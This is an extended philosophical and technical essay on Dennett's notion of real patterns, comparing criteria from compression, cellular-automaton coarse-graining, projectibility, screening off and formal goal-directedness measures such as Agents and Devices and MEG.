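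These were elementary cellular automata, which have a single row of cells instead of a grid. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The three cells can have eight combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a random row of 64 cells would look after 48 ticks. With rule 15, the models soon predicted as well as possible and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the results looked purely random. With rule 54, which produces moving objects like gliders, they kept improving with more computing power and learned far more structure.

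In another test with rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly, while the other could work through the ticks in between. With modest computing power, the direct model did better, and it learned more structure as that power increased. Above a threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better with a much shorter program, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. The high-level patterns were worth learning only below that threshold. Finzi and colleagues think this reversal is uncommon in natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

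### When there is no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no complete shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million ticks requires running it for a million ticks, or doing an equivalent amount of computation. After experimenting with cellular automata, he conjectured that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible. He also thought irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this explains why physicists struggle with complex systems.

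If so, we might expect high-level prediction to fail for such systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, object that this assumes we want to predict every detail. They looked for ways to coarse-grain the 256 elementary rules, replacing each block of N cells with one cell and each N ticks with one tick. They accepted a coarse rule only if, for every starting row, running the original rule for N ticks and then grouping the cells gave the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the coarse rule for one tick.

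In Rule 184, for example, a simple model of traffic, each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if the next cell is empty and otherwise stays put. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair contained no cars, one car or two. The resulting coarse rule doesn't track which half of a pair a lone car is in, but it still tracks the empty stretches, the flowing traffic and the jams exactly.

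Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class of behaviour Wolfram identified. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they lacked the computing power to coarse-grain these. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the full search for coarse-grainings between elementary rules from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. They found 56 new ones, but none for those 16 rules, and left open whether any exist.

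The figure of 240 overstates how much of interest we can predict, because some of the coarse versions carry very little information. Rule 146 looks random and may be irreducible. If we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which every black region steadily shrinks. But in a random row only one block in eight starts out black, and after one coarse tick only one in 512 is black. The coarse rule correctly predicts "not all black" for almost every block, but it doesn't describe the complicated activity inside the blocks.

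Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, since it can act as a universal computer. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the next tick. They treated each block of five cells as one coarse cell, black if the block is 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so the coarse row is white from the first coarse tick onwards. They admit that this is trivial. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, their earlier report on the same work, describes a less trivial case, in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a process that is easy to predict, but this system is two unconnected ones side by side.

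They had more success with a universal automaton that has 14 states per cell. After filling in the parts of its rule that its designers had left unspecified, they found a coarse version with four states. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything more complicated. An irreducible system can therefore have features that are easy to predict, though they may not be the features we care about.

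Requiring a coarse version to be exact also excludes many useful patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse version of rule 54 is again rule 0, yet Finzi and colleagues' models learned a great deal about rule 54. Gliders in Life and beliefs in people are also patterns that usually hold, but not always. The intentional stance might therefore still help predict a system that has no exact coarse version.

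Most of the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained had several valid coarse versions. They concluded that we can choose which of these to use as a description, but the system determines which ones are valid.

### What the Martians would miss

Nozick's Martians could predict people particle by particle, as an observer with enough computing power could predict the Life chess player cell by cell. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle that might have collided with the husband's car, and the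 human's success without these calculations looks like magic to it.

The Martian also needs far more data than the human, who needs only one side of a telephone call. Physical influences can travel at up to the speed of light, so an exact prediction of what will happen at the house in an hour requires the state of everything within a light-hour, a region that reaches beyond Jupiter.

Even if Martians who didn't see us as having beliefs would miss a real pattern, as Dennett claims, they could still predict every event. They could also rerun the calculation with different sound waves to work out what would have happened if Mrs Gardner had asked for beer. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the Martians' V contains every predictor, so redescribing particles in terms of beliefs gives them no more information about what people will do.

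The Martians could calculate the final position of every particle and still not know whether he brought wine, because they would also need to know which of countless arrangements of particles count as bringing wine. They would need a similar grouping to identify causes. Dennett gives the example of a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. Changing the sign's meaning affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface does. The Martians could confirm this by simulating thousands of signs, but only if they sorted the signs by meaning.

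Israeli and Goldenfeld's work supports Dennett's view that the intentional pattern exists for every observer. Whether the blocks of a cellular automaton follow a rule of their own is a fact about the automaton, however much computing power the observer has. Similarly, the Martians could check whether people who bet on each other's beliefs and desires win more often than chance, and if they never did, they would miss a fact. But rule 110's reduction to rule 0 is also an objective fact, and hardly anyone would care if the Martians missed it. The intentional pattern matters to us because our computing power is limited and the pattern saves us so much work. Dennett can't use that saving to explain why observers with unlimited computing power should take an interest in the pattern.

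### Churchland's bet

Churchland bets that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs, although he once called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" that no other theory of human behaviour had surpassed. He objects that it simplifies what goes on in the brain, and compares a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. Dennett agrees that words make our states of mind look more definite than they are. Churchland thinks that a science of the brain states themselves would make folk psychology useless, except perhaps in the rush of daily life.

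Dennett again replies that a neuron-level description would lead to fewer errors but take too much effort to use. He compares giving up talk of beliefs in favor of neurons to giving up talk of tables and chairs because physics describes them as particles.

This reply depends on how much effort computation takes. A computer might one day run a model of someone's brain and report the result, so that using the better theory would take a person no effort. In Finzi and colleagues' test with rule 54, the step-by-step method overtook the high-level one once the models had enough computing power. But a brain model would also need detailed measurements of that particular brain, which would be of little use for predicting anyone else, whereas any English speaker can make the prediction after hearing Mrs Gardner's half of the conversation.

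Churchland could also answer that the ease of talking about beliefs doesn't show that they exist. People still say that the sun rises, though they know that the Earth turns. If neuroscience showed that nothing in the brain resembles a belief, we might still talk about beliefs for convenience while thinking that there are none. Dennett would reply that beliefs are real if attributing them predicts behavior reliably and efficiently, but Churchland rejects that criterion.

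Dennett's argument about computation also applies only to very detailed descriptions. Churchland could win his bet with a pattern somewhere between neurons and beliefs that is nearly as easy to use as folk psychology and more accurate. Dennett concedes this is possible and invites anyone who wants to bet on it to discuss the odds with him.

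## Criteria for which patterns are real

Dennett can leave Churchland's bet open because, on Dennett's test, several competing patterns can be real at once. Many philosophers think far too many patterns pass that test. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected early on that the notion of a pattern is "too weak and indeterminate" for Dennett's purposes.

One problem, as Suñé and Martínez point out, is that the test applies to a body of data as a whole. If some description is shorter than the bit map, the data contain a pattern, but we don't know which things count as patterns in them. Suppose that crediting a woman with ordinary beliefs and desires greatly shortens a record of her day. If we added a belief in ghosts that never affects anything she does, the whole description would still be shorter than the bit map. We need a reason to count her belief that it is raining,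 but not her supposed belief in ghosts, as a real pattern.

### Projectibility and non-redundancy

James Ladyman and Don Ross gave the best-known stricter definition in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They agreed with Dennett that real patterns support prediction. But as McAllister explains, they wanted to avoid an explosion in the number of real patterns, and they didn't want a pattern's reality to depend on how much noise an observer will put up with. They call a pattern real if it meets two conditions:

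1. It "is projectible".
2. It "has a model that carries information about at least one pattern", which we can call D, and the encoding it uses has a lower logical depth than D's bit map. In addition, D "is not projectible by a physically possible device" that works from "another real pattern of lower logical depth".

Ladyman and Ross say that x projects y if we can calculate y from x. For example, we can calculate where a planet will be next month from the present positions and velocities of the bodies around it. A pattern such as the law of gravity is projectible because it allows calculations like this for many cases that nobody has observed. They require many cases to exclude a device that only stores one question with its answer. Suñé and Martínez reply that a device could store a long list of questions and answers, so they also require the machine that does the calculating to be very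 simple.

Under the second condition, a real pattern must reduce the running time needed to produce some body of data (logical depth measures running time, not length). It must also not be redundant, as it would be if something simpler already let us calculate all of D. The words "physically possible" exclude imaginary observers, such as one who could see the whole universe from outside. Suñé and Martínez call the underlying idea the non-redundancy principle, under which a pattern is real if and only if we need it to reconstruct the data without loss.

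A pattern can be real even if it captures only some of the information in the data. Geneticists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where the base C comes directly before G unusually often. Nobody could reconstruct a genome from a map of its CpG islands, but they are still an important pattern in it. Beliefs and goals are partial in the same way, since knowing that Mrs Gardner wants wine doesn't describe most of her evening. The minimum description length principle therefore can't determine by itself which individual regularities are real, because it selects one model of everything regular in the data.

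### A true fragment padded with noise

Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't enforce their own principle. To make the argument precise, they replace logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which makes no difference in their example. They also use conditional complexity, K(D|P), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it can use P as an input. A program that prints a recorded conversation can be shorter, for example, if it can consult a library of statistics about speech. The information that P carries about D is the number of bits it saves:

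I(D:P) = K(D) − K(D|P)

On their simplified version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, P is real if there is a dataset D such that:

- I(D:P) > 0, so P carries some information about D.
- There is no Q for which K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P), so nothing simpler than P determines D completely.

Suñé and Martínez then build a 1,200 MB dataset, D. They join three random 200 MB strings, A1, A2 and A3, into a 600 MB string, A, and put two copies of A one after the other to form D. Since A is random, no program much shorter than 600 MB can print D. They also make a string Q by adding 200 MB of unrelated random digits to A1.

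| String | Length | Length of program still needed to print D | Information about D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes | about 600 MB |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB |
| Q (A1 plus noise) | 400 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB |

A should count as real because D is A written twice. A1 should count too, because researchers who found only that A1 occurs twice would have learned something valuable about D. Q should not count, because a program that receives Q has to discard the second half and continue with A1, so the extra 200 MB are useless.

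But Q passes, because it carries information about D and nothing simpler than Q determines D completely. Any string that determines D completely must be about 600 MB long, so every string under 600 MB that carries any information about D also counts as real. Adding noise to a good pattern therefore produces more patterns that count as real.

McAllister reads the same condition in the opposite way, as leaving at most one real pattern in any dataset, because the most economical pattern disqualifies all the others. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, this holds only for patterns that each determine the whole dataset. In their example, A1, A2 and A3 all count as real alongside A, so the definition admits too many patterns.

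### Removing the padding

Always rejecting the longer of two strings would remove Q, but it would also wrongly reject A1 in favour of the first half of A2, which describes a different part of D. We need to know whether two strings carry the same information, not merely the same amount.

Suñé and Martínez therefore call Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

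This means that once a program has P, giving it Q as well doesn't make it any shorter, and P is the simpler of the two. They then define a pattern as real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset. The padded string is now dispensable, because A1 is simpler and contains all the information that Q does. A1 is not dispensable, because it is random and nothing simpler could contain all its information.

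The new definition rules out padding, but it still counts far more patterns as real than the non-redundancy principle seems to allow. Any long stretch of A still counts as real for the same reason A1 does, and a string of 4.8 billion bits contains more than 10¹⁹ different stretches. Someone who already has A needs none of them to reconstruct D.

Whether a pattern counts as real also depends on the choice of dataset. If we write any random string out twice and call the result a dataset, the string counts as a real pattern. Suñé and Martínez accept this and conclude that their definition, like Ladyman and Ross's, is interesting only for genuine datasets that come from empirical research. They leave open what makes a dataset genuine. Because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, we also can't always tell whether a pattern is dispensable.

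### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Real research data can still mislead scientists if they have to interpret them heavily before a pattern appears. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal in its brain that correlated with thinking about other people's points of view. They did this to warn neuroscientists that processing raw measurements into a map of brain activity can create patterns that aren't in the brain.

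In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposes that a pattern in a physical system is real to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. His criterion measures how hard it is to find the pattern in the system, whereas Dennett's measures how much the pattern shortens the description of some data.

An observer can translate groups of cells in the Game of Life chess machine into chess symbols, using one key for every move. Someone could also write a key that turns a board of random cells into a game of chess, by listing which move each tick stands for. But because the random cells don't encode the game, this key needs a new entry for every move. At 4.9 bits a move, it would grow by about 390 bits over a game of 80 moves.

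The translation also has to be faithful to the system. Otherwise, a short program could ignore the cells and print any simple pattern. But even a faithful translation can be trivial, like the short one that turns rule 110 into a row that stays white forever. Millhouse's criterion is therefore better at exposing patterns that observers have read into a system than at identifying the ones worth describing.

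### What a fluid has in common with a belief

Wallace (2024) holds in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that whether a pattern is real depends on how much we can explain, and how reliably we can predict, with theories that include it. He calls this principle Dennett's Criterion. His essay appears alongside the chapters by Ladyman and McAllister in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026), edited by Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Don Ross.

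Wallace asks us to imagine a sealed box of water a few centimetres across. Physicists can describe the water as about 10²⁴ molecules, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. They can also describe it as a fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly across the box and follow the Navier–Stokes equations. The molecular description includes no fluid, yet it would be absurd to deny that the box contains one.

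He considers three other ways to reconcile the two descriptions and rejects them all:

- The two theories might simply cover separate subjects. But physicists have derived the fluid equations from the behaviour of the molecules, and in many cases have calculated properties such as viscosity that match experiments.
- The fluid might be the sum of the molecules. But the molecules are scattered through empty space while the fluid is continuous, and the clearest derivations don't identify the fluid with a sum of molecules.
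- The fluid might be a convenient fiction. But molecules depend on deeper physics in the same way, as do electrons and probably even space and time. Almost everything would then be a fiction, including physicists.

Wallace concludes that a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of its molecules, and that it is real because fluid dynamics explains and predicts so much. He has used the same criterion to argue that the worlds in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics really exist.

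He admits that it doesn't explain what we add by calling a pattern "real". We can't just mean that the pattern exists, because comparing real patterns with unreal ones already treats both as existing. We can't just mean that the label is useful either, since a physicist who uses fluid dynamics without calling fluids real does the same physics. If two philosophers propose slightly different standards of usefulness, it is hard to see what could show which is right.

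Wallace responds by starting with the mathematics instead of a list of objects. Under certain conditions, the equations for the molecules approximately contain the equations for the fluid, regardless of what anyone finds useful. Convenience matters only when we put the mathematics into words. For example, fluid dynamics works equally well whether we treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or the other way round.

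Wallace thinks that beliefs exist in the same sense as fluids, at the scales and in the circumstances where talk of beliefs works. He offers this tentatively, because psychology is much less mathematical than physics. The comparison is also incomplete, because nobody has derived folk psychology from neuroscience the way physicists have derived fluid dynamics from the physics of molecules. We know that beliefs are useful for prediction, but we don't yet have the mathematical derivation that Wallace would use instead of usefulness as the criterion for what is real.

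### Kettles, viruses and trout-turkeys

In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson look for facts about the world that make a higher-level description work. They call an entity emergent, and say scientific realists should accept it, if it takes part in a novel dependency that screens off lower-level details. The rainforest is Ross's metaphor for a world that includes the objects of every science, in contrast to the desert of philosophers who accept only the most fundamental objects.

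They explain screening off with a kettle. Let A be the event that the water boils, B the fact that it is at 100°C, and L a full description of how its molecules are moving. The molecules matter, because the water is more likely to boil if they move fast:

P(A|L) > P(A)

But once we know the temperature, the details of the molecules tell us almost nothing more about whether the water will boil:

P(A|B and L) ≈ P(A|B)

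The approximation allows for rare exceptions, such as stray debris breaking a glider in Life. In other cases, the lower-level details still matter. A doctor who knows a patient's total cholesterol can predict heart disease better by also finding out how much of it is the low-density kind. Franklin and Robertson don't count total cholesterol as emergent because it doesn't screen off these details.

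A dependency is novel if it differs in type from the dependencies among the parts. When two stars orbit each other, we can predict the pair's path around a black hole from their common centre of mass, without following each star. But the pair obeys the same law of gravity as each star does, so its dependencies aren't novel, and Franklin and Robertson see no reason to count it as an additional thing that exists.

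The tobacco mosaic virus passes both tests. It consists of 2,130 copies of one protein around a strand of RNA, which form a rod 300 nanometres long. If we know that the virus is active, we can predict that an infected plant's leaves will mottle, and we don't have to follow the individual molecules to do so. The virus can also do something that its amino acids can't do on their own. Franklin and Robertson expect biologists to explain the virus entirely from its parts one day, but they don't think this would make it any less real. Beliefs would likewise be no less real if neuroscientists explained how the brain produces the behaviour we predict from them.

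A trout-turkey, an imaginary object made of one particular trout and one particular turkey, fails the screening-off test. To predict where it will go, we have to find out where the trout and the turkey are each going, so no fact about the whole lets us ignore the parts. Dennett's lost sock center fails for the same reason, which helps to explain why it is useless. Franklin and Robertson think screening off also makes short descriptions possible. If they are right, we can often recognise a real pattern without counting bits.

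### Kepler and the stenographer

Measures of compression also face a problem when the data are a written record. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Kepler with a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The stenographer also produces a much shorter book, but nobody learns anything about the planets from it.

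Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because we can shorten the same data using very different regularities. Kepler shortens Brahe's records using regularities in how planets move, while a stenographer shortens them using regularities in how Brahe wrote. The shorthand would work on another book with the same notation, but it wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be tomorrow.

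They write the aim of someone who wants to understand a subject as finding the model M that minimises

L(D_future|M) + λL(M)

This resembles the total description length, except that the data are observations nobody has made yet. The number λ sets how much weight to give simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set it high, while an ethnographer studying the details of one culture might set it low. In practice we have only past data, so we may choose a model that fits them because of some superficial regularity.

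Ladyman and Ross's requirement of projectibility doesn't fully solve this problem. The shorthand is projectible too, since it would also shorten future catalogues, but the real pattern it captures is in Brahe's notation rather than in the sky. We could make the same mistake with beliefs. Suppose we know a man only through his neighbour's diary, and attributing a grudge to him shortens the diary. This could be because he acts on a grudge, or because the neighbour describes everything he does in the same resentful phrases. To find out which, we would have to check whether the grudge also helps predict what he does when the neighbour isn't writing.

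Whether a compression brings understanding depends on what we are trying to understand, and even a smaller set of basic ideas may not help. Logicians can define every connective, including "and", "or" and "not", from the Sheffer stroke, where A↑B means "not both A and B". This leaves only one symbol to learn, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann say that the stroke makes everyday reasoning harder, although its discovery taught logicians something important about logic.

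Ladyman thinks scientists should accept an object only if it shows up under several kinds of measurement, preferably at different scales and in different fields. This requirement would separate Kepler's laws from the shorthand. The physicist Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin had counted them by quite different methods and got matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale features of rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after measuring magnetism on the ocean floor.

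Ladyman means this partly as advice about evidence, since independent methods are unlikely to share an error. He also means that a real object has effects of more than one kind. Astronomers can detect a planet's orbit with many different instruments, whereas the regularities the stenographer uses appear only in Brahe's way of writing.

### Whether every pattern is real

These criteria all assume that some patterns aren't real. McAllister argues that if any pattern is real, then all of them are. He begins with a fact about arithmetic. For any dataset E and any pattern A of the same length, we can write

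E = A + R

where R is whatever remains after we subtract A. We could subtract a perfect sine wave, or the outline of a face, from a set of measurements of sea height and call the rest noise. Every dataset therefore contains every pattern at some level of noise, so we need a way to tell which ones correspond to something in the world. McAllister says that a fair criterion can't assume in advance what the world contains, and can't depend on our own choices, such as a rule that noise must stay below 10%. He objects to the phrase "physically possible device" in Ladyman and Ross's definition because it relies on what physics already tells us about the world.

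McAllister doesn't think projectibility is a fair criterion. Suppose two patterns both fit some data with 20% noise. In new data, the first still has 20% noise, but the second has 40%. Most people would say the second pattern has failed, but he says we have only learned that it is noisier than we thought.

He rejects economy of description as a criterion with another thought experiment, in which a real cause produces one pattern in an experiment's data and a second, bogus pattern has no cause. By changing the other influences on the measurements, we could add so much noise that the bogus pattern compresses the new data better than the real one. By that criterion, we would then have to call the bogus pattern real.

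McAllister also argues that since the world causes everything in a dataset, something in the world must cause each of the dataset's components, including those we treat as noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left on their measurements, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used them to study how the amount of ozone changed during the twentieth century.

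These arguments don't show that every pattern is real. The noise level at which a pattern stops helping us predict better than chance isn't arbitrary. If black and white dots are equally common, for example, a pattern that is wrong half the time saves no bits. The thought experiment about the bogus pattern is also doubtful. If we arrange the influences so that this pattern reliably fits the data, our arrangement causes it. If it fits only by luck, it will probably fail when we repeat the experiment.

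The positive argument rests on a mistake, because the terms of a sum need not correspond to separate causes. We can write a 3-metre rise in sea level as 100 metres minus 97 metres, but nothing need have raised the sea by 100 metres. The ozone example shows that what one scientist treats as noise can be evidence for another, but not that all noise is evidence of something.

Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, agrees with McAllister that absurd patterns count as patterns but doesn't think this is a problem. On Andersen's definition, a pattern consists of conditions for identifying its instances and a tolerance for noise or error. We must be able to check whether the pattern is present and, in at least some cases, get a definite yes or no. Compression is good evidence of a pattern but isn't part of the definition, because something as intricate as a fingerprint can recur without having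 a short description.

Critics object that this definition includes what Andersen calls philosophically perverse patterns, such as every third car that passes a junction, or an object made of the tip of someone's nose and a distant mountain. Andersen replies that a definition doesn't have to prevent people from using it badly, just as the rules of chess don't prevent a player from losing on purpose. Andersen suggests letting the inventor of a perverse pattern try to do science with it. Scientists use patterns to design measurements, draw inferences and find further patterns, and the nose-and-mountain object doesn't help with any of these.

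Andersen proposes two norms for choosing patterns. Cohesion means that the patterns in one field should fit together. Ecologists, for example, use a set of equations to connect predators, prey and their population sizes. Coherence means that researchers should be able to trace connections between the patterns of different fields without having to reduce one field to another.

This explains well why nobody studies noses and mountains, but it changes the question from which patterns are real to which ones are useful in research. Cohesion also isn't enough, since astrologers connect their signs, houses and planets in an elaborate system. Astrology fails because nobody gets rich by betting on it, as Dennett pointed out, and because it doesn't fit with science.

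### One belief under each criterion

We can compare the criteria by applying them to Mrs Gardner's belief that her husband is bringing his boss home. The belief helps us predict things that nobody has seen yet. She will probably set another place at the table, and she won't be surprised when two people get out of the car. If the boss cancelled, she would put the extra plate away. The belief is therefore projectible. Nobody knows of a simpler pattern from which to calculate her whole evening, so the belief seems to pass both of Ladyman and Ross's conditions.

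A belief that the boss is coming and that ghosts exist would also pass, even if the part about ghosts never affected anything she did. That part is like the 200 MB of noise attached to the true fragment. Suñé and Martínez's definition excludes the combined belief, because the belief about the boss alone is simpler and carries the same information.

Their definition might exclude the boss as well if our only data were the places at the table, because "She expects a guest" would be simpler and just as informative. But a pattern needs to be indispensable for only one genuine dataset, and a recording of her conversation at dinner would probably be enough. Their definition gives no reason to prefer either of two conflicting attributions that carry the same information and are equally simple, since neither makes the other dispensable.

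Wallace would call the belief real because a theory that includes beliefs explains and predicts what Mrs Gardner does. Millhouse's criterion gives no definite answer yet, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that could translate her physical states into beliefs, and nobody has written such a program. The two criteria could give different answers if beliefs remained useful for prediction but the shortest program turned out to be very long.

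On Franklin and Robertson's account, the belief should screen off the details of how she came to have it. If she knows that the boss is coming, she should prepare in much the same way whether she heard by telephone or read it in a note, and whichever neurons were involved. But if she ignored notes and took only telephone calls seriously, we would need to know how she heard, and "she believes that the boss is coming" would be too crude a description, as total cholesterol is.

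Ladyman would want several kinds of evidence. We could listen to what the woman says on the telephone, watch what she does in the kitchen and see whether she looks surprised when the car arrives. These are less independent of one another than Perrin's ways of counting atoms, because we interpret both her words and her actions by assuming that she is rational. A measurement of her pulse when the boss walks in would depend less on that assumption.

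McAllister would accept the belief, but he would also have to accept any pattern that an astrologer found in the same evening. Andersen would count both as patterns but choose the belief, because it fits with what Mrs Gardner wants, hears and says, and because it helps us predict what she will do next.

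## Tests for whether a system is better described by goals

Deciding whether Mrs Gardner's belief is real takes a lot of judgement, because nobody can list everything she might do or calculate how probable each action is. Computer scientists have designed tests that replace some of this judgement with calculation, mostly for very simple systems, whose possible actions an observer can list.

### Twenty moves on a grid

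Suppose a robot makes 20 moves on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step it tries to go up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall is in the way. An observer with no idea what it will do gives each direction the same probability, so recording each move takes 2 bits and recording the whole run takes 40.

The robot starts in the bottom left corner. Inner walls leave only two short routes to the top right corner. One goes along the bottom and up the right side, and the other goes up the left side and along the top. An obstacle just above the starting cell blocks the left route. The robot moves nine cells right and nine cells up, which takes it to the top right corner. It also bumps into the outer wall twice, once on each side.

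An observer who thinks the robot wants to reach that corner might give the best move a probability of 90% at each step and split the other 10% evenly among the remaining three. The 18 best moves then take 0.15 bits each and the two bumps take 4.9 each, or about 12.6 bits in all. Naming the target takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because it could be any of the 100 cells. The total is 19.2 bits, less than half of 40. (This leaves out the map of the walls and the method of finding the shortest route, which the observer has to know already.)

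Another observer might say that the robot goes right for ten moves and then up for ten, with the same 10% error rate. Naming the two directions takes 4 bits, and specifying which of the 20 moves it turns after takes 4.3. This description fits the same 18 moves, so the total, including the bits for errors, is 20.9. The goal description is only 1.7 bits shorter, which is too small a difference to choose between them. If the second observer could say "turn up at the wall", the fixed route might be the shorter description.

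We can test which description predicts better by moving the obstacle to the bottom edge, just to the right of the starting cell. The short route now goes up the left side and along the top. If the robot takes it, again with one bump on each side, the goal predicts the new run as well as the old one, and recording the moves using the goal takes another 12.6 bits. The fixed route is wrong about almost every move, so recording them using that route takes about 93 bits, more than twice as many as guessing. But if the robot keeps trying to move right into the obstacle, the fixed route predicts its moves better.

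### Agents and devices

Comparing a goal with a fixed route is a small version of the test that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Describing a system as a device means giving a rule that leads directly from its inputs to its outputs, and describing it as an agent means giving the goal it pursues. The paper leaves the design stance out of the comparison.

Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal does, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a mechanism takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas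 "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The test starts from a record of a system's inputs and actions. The observer also needs a set of possible devices and a set of possible agents, and gives each member a weight according to how plausible it is before seeing the record. M_d is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over the devices, and M_g is the same average for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

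P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

One option is to weight each n-bit description by 2⁻ⁿ, which makes the test close to comparing total description lengths.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. As an agent, it wanted one of the four balloons and took the best step towards it, apart from occasional errors. The test averaged over all possible error rates. Converted to bits, the results were:

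| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the run to the magenta balloon makes the triangle about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The slow run to the blue balloon also indicates an agent, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even a clumsy route there is unlikely without a goal.

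Some of these results depend heavily on the descriptions that the observer allows. The triangle that changed its target takes only 44 bits to describe as an agent because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals in that run. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the description would take 133 bits, and the test would have classed the triangle as a device. The four goals in the test also didn't include avoiding walls, which Orseau and colleagues say we might be tempted to see as the goal of the triangle that turned at them. The test therefore shows only that this triangle wasn't looking for a balloon.

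Another limitation is that the test divides all the probability between the two descriptions, even when neither captures a pattern. In the random run, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, although guessing each of the 100 moves would take just 200 bits, fewer than either description.

The computation needed for planning also matters. The experiment did not count the computation agents used to find the best route. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description on a general-purpose computer can include a planning program, so describing a system by its goal can shorten the description by at most about the length of that program. They suggest a prior that penalises long running times as well as long programs, much as Levin's measure does. But if the prior still ignored the time agents spend planning, almost everything could look like an agent, so it would also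 have to penalise agents more heavily for complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

### Scoring how much a goal helps

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of a choice between two kinds of description. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions.

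The calculation needs the system's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. It also needs a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent with that goal would want it. Few real agents pursue a goal perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success. For each level, they find the policy that achieves it on average but is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

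π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is an action, E[U | d, s] is the utility the action can be expected to bring, and the sum covers every available action d′. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. MEG uses the β that predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log 1/n ) ]

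The sum now covers all the system's decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each one.

For example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and its absence −1, the best-fitting β is log 2, with which the model also predicts 80%. The score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

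At 20% noise, the bar code pattern would save the same 0.28 bits per dot. MEG therefore measures how much a goal shortens the description of the data, but doesn't count the length of the goal itself. For the robot on the grid, it would leave out the 6.6 bits needed to name the target.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and that multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. They suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a high score on a long task may mean less than a lower one on a short task.

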